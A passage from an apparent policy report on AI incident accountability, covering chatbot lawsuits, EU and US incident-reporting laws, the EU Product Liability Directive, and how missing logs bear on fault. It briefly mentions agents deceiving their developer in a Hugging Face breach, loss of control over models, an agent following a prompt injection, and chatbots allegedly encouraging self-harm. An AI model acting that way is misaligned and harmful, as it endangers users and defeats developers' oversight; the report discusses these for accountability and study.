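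Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. This is only weak evidence in Character.ai's favour, because the company had added tools for users in crisis and restricted open-ended chats for minors after the conversations took place. Those changes are also weak evidence against the company, as most later repairs are.

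The suit that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 is harder to assess. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Both claims count as alleged, but OpenAI's is specific enough to check. If a competitor had stronger protections for children at the time, that would contradict OpenAI's claim and suggest that it could have provided them too.

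Courts may never resolve either dispute. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets by an app maker, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The review lists only one substantive ruling, in the Setzer case in May 2025. The judge let most of the claims proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm them. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026. After a settlement, the public usually has the complaint but nothing to check it against.

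Character.AI has also gone bankrupt, so evidence about its chatbots could be lost. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general have asked for privacy protections in any sale of the company, because it holds users' private conversations about their mental health. Those conversations are also the best record of what the chatbots did. If a buyer deletes them to protect users, nobody will be able to test the allegations properly.

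Lawsuits are the most likely way for an ordinary victim to obtain internal documents, but only when the harm is serious, the defendant has money, and the case lasts long enough for documents to be disclosed.

### What reporting laws require

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The laws differ in what they cover, and most of the reports go to officials rather than the public.

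| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 (the most advanced models) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency office, or another suitable authority for imminent risks |
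| New York's RAISE Act (the most advanced models) | The same as in California | 72 hours | A state office |

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules.

The EU places separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how a developer can comply. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for the chain of events behind a serious incident and "a root cause analysis", including the outputs that led to the incident and what had contributed to those outputs. The final code of July 2025 kept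 the root cause analysis.

That is the closest any of these rules comes to the evidence the tests require. But when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information it should draw on. On the Commission's form for high-risk systems, companies at first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, and they give the definitive answer in a later report. This is sensible when a company has just days to respond, but it means the later report is the one that matters for judging fault.

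California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an incident must involve one of four things: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Only deception of this kind can trigger a report before anyone is harmed.

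The law would probably not cover most of the incidents in this report. A suicide after conversations with a companion chatbot involves a death, but hardly a loss of control over an advanced model in the sense the law seems to intend. The Hugging Face breach involved a loss of control but no bodily injury, so it would qualify only if the agents' deception had materially raised the risk of catastrophe, which is debatable.

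Even a report that meets every requirement may never become public. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a security flaw can help attackers, and companies may write more frankly for a regulator than for the public. But outsiders can't judge a company from a summary that doesn't name it. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing parts of incident reports so that outsiders can check whether the regulator acted on them.

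### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will give people harmed by AI another way to obtain evidence. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules.

Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Three features of the directive are relevant when evidence is missing.

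A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

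The company also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which can be years after release for a chatbot that its developer keeps updating. Countries may exclude this defence.

The defence resembles the documentation test but is stricter on the company. It depends on the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not on what the company ought to have read, so even an obscure paper could defeat it. It also does not help a company that knew about a problem but had no adequate fix. A developer whose agent follows a prompt injection could not claim that the weakness was undiscoverable. The developer would have to argue that the product was not defective, because the public is not entitled to expect an agent that resists every such attack.

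Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data that they did not use professionally.

A judgment under the directive will often be weak evidence that a company skipped a practice. The court can hold a company liable without deciding whether a precaution was affordable, as in the Tesla case. It may also have presumed the defect because the company failed to produce its logs. Anyone citing such a judgment should check whether the defect was proven or presumed.

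### Who should bear the cost of missing evidence

Under the directive, missing evidence counts against the party that should have produced it. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1970, when it required a hotel to prove that its lack of a lifeguard had not caused two drownings. The case for doing the same with AI companies is strong, because they can retrieve a log in minutes, while an injured user may be unable to obtain it at all. If missing logs always protected the company, it would also have a legal incentive not to keep any.

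Companies can also have respectable reasons for lacking evidence. A company may have deleted conversations on schedule before anybody complained, or promised a hospital that it would never store them. A small firm may not have the staff to reconstruct what its supplier's model did. If every gap counts against companies, they will record everything their users type, which many users would hate.

If a company doesn't publish its logs after an incident, its silence is weaker evidence of carelessness the more often careful companies also stay silent. Suppose half of the companies involved in a certain kind of incident were careless, and that 60% of the careful companies voluntarily publish their logs but only 20% of the careless ones do. Careless companies are then twice as likely to stay silent, and the chance that a silent company was careless rises from 50% to 67%, which is a reason for suspicion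 but a poor basis for a verdict.

Now suppose a court orders disclosure and promises to protect private data and trade secrets. If 5% of careful companies and half of careless ones still refuse, a refusal raises the chance that a company was careless to 91%. The directive's presumption is therefore much easier to defend than a critic's claim that a company must be hiding something because it has not published its logs. The presumption applies only after the claimant has made a plausible case and a court has asked for particular evidence.

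It is highly suspicious if a company deletes a conversation the day after a complaint, while deletion after 30 days under a policy that applies to everyone reveals almost nothing. Courts can reasonably treat a company that failed to keep a record it should have kept more like one that refuses an order to produce one.

Outside court, nobody has ordered disclosure, so missing evidence should normally leave a claim at "unknown". Poor record-keeping deserves criticism in its own right and may justify making a company pay, but it is rarely the lapse that led to the incident, because keeping a log would seldom have prevented the harm.
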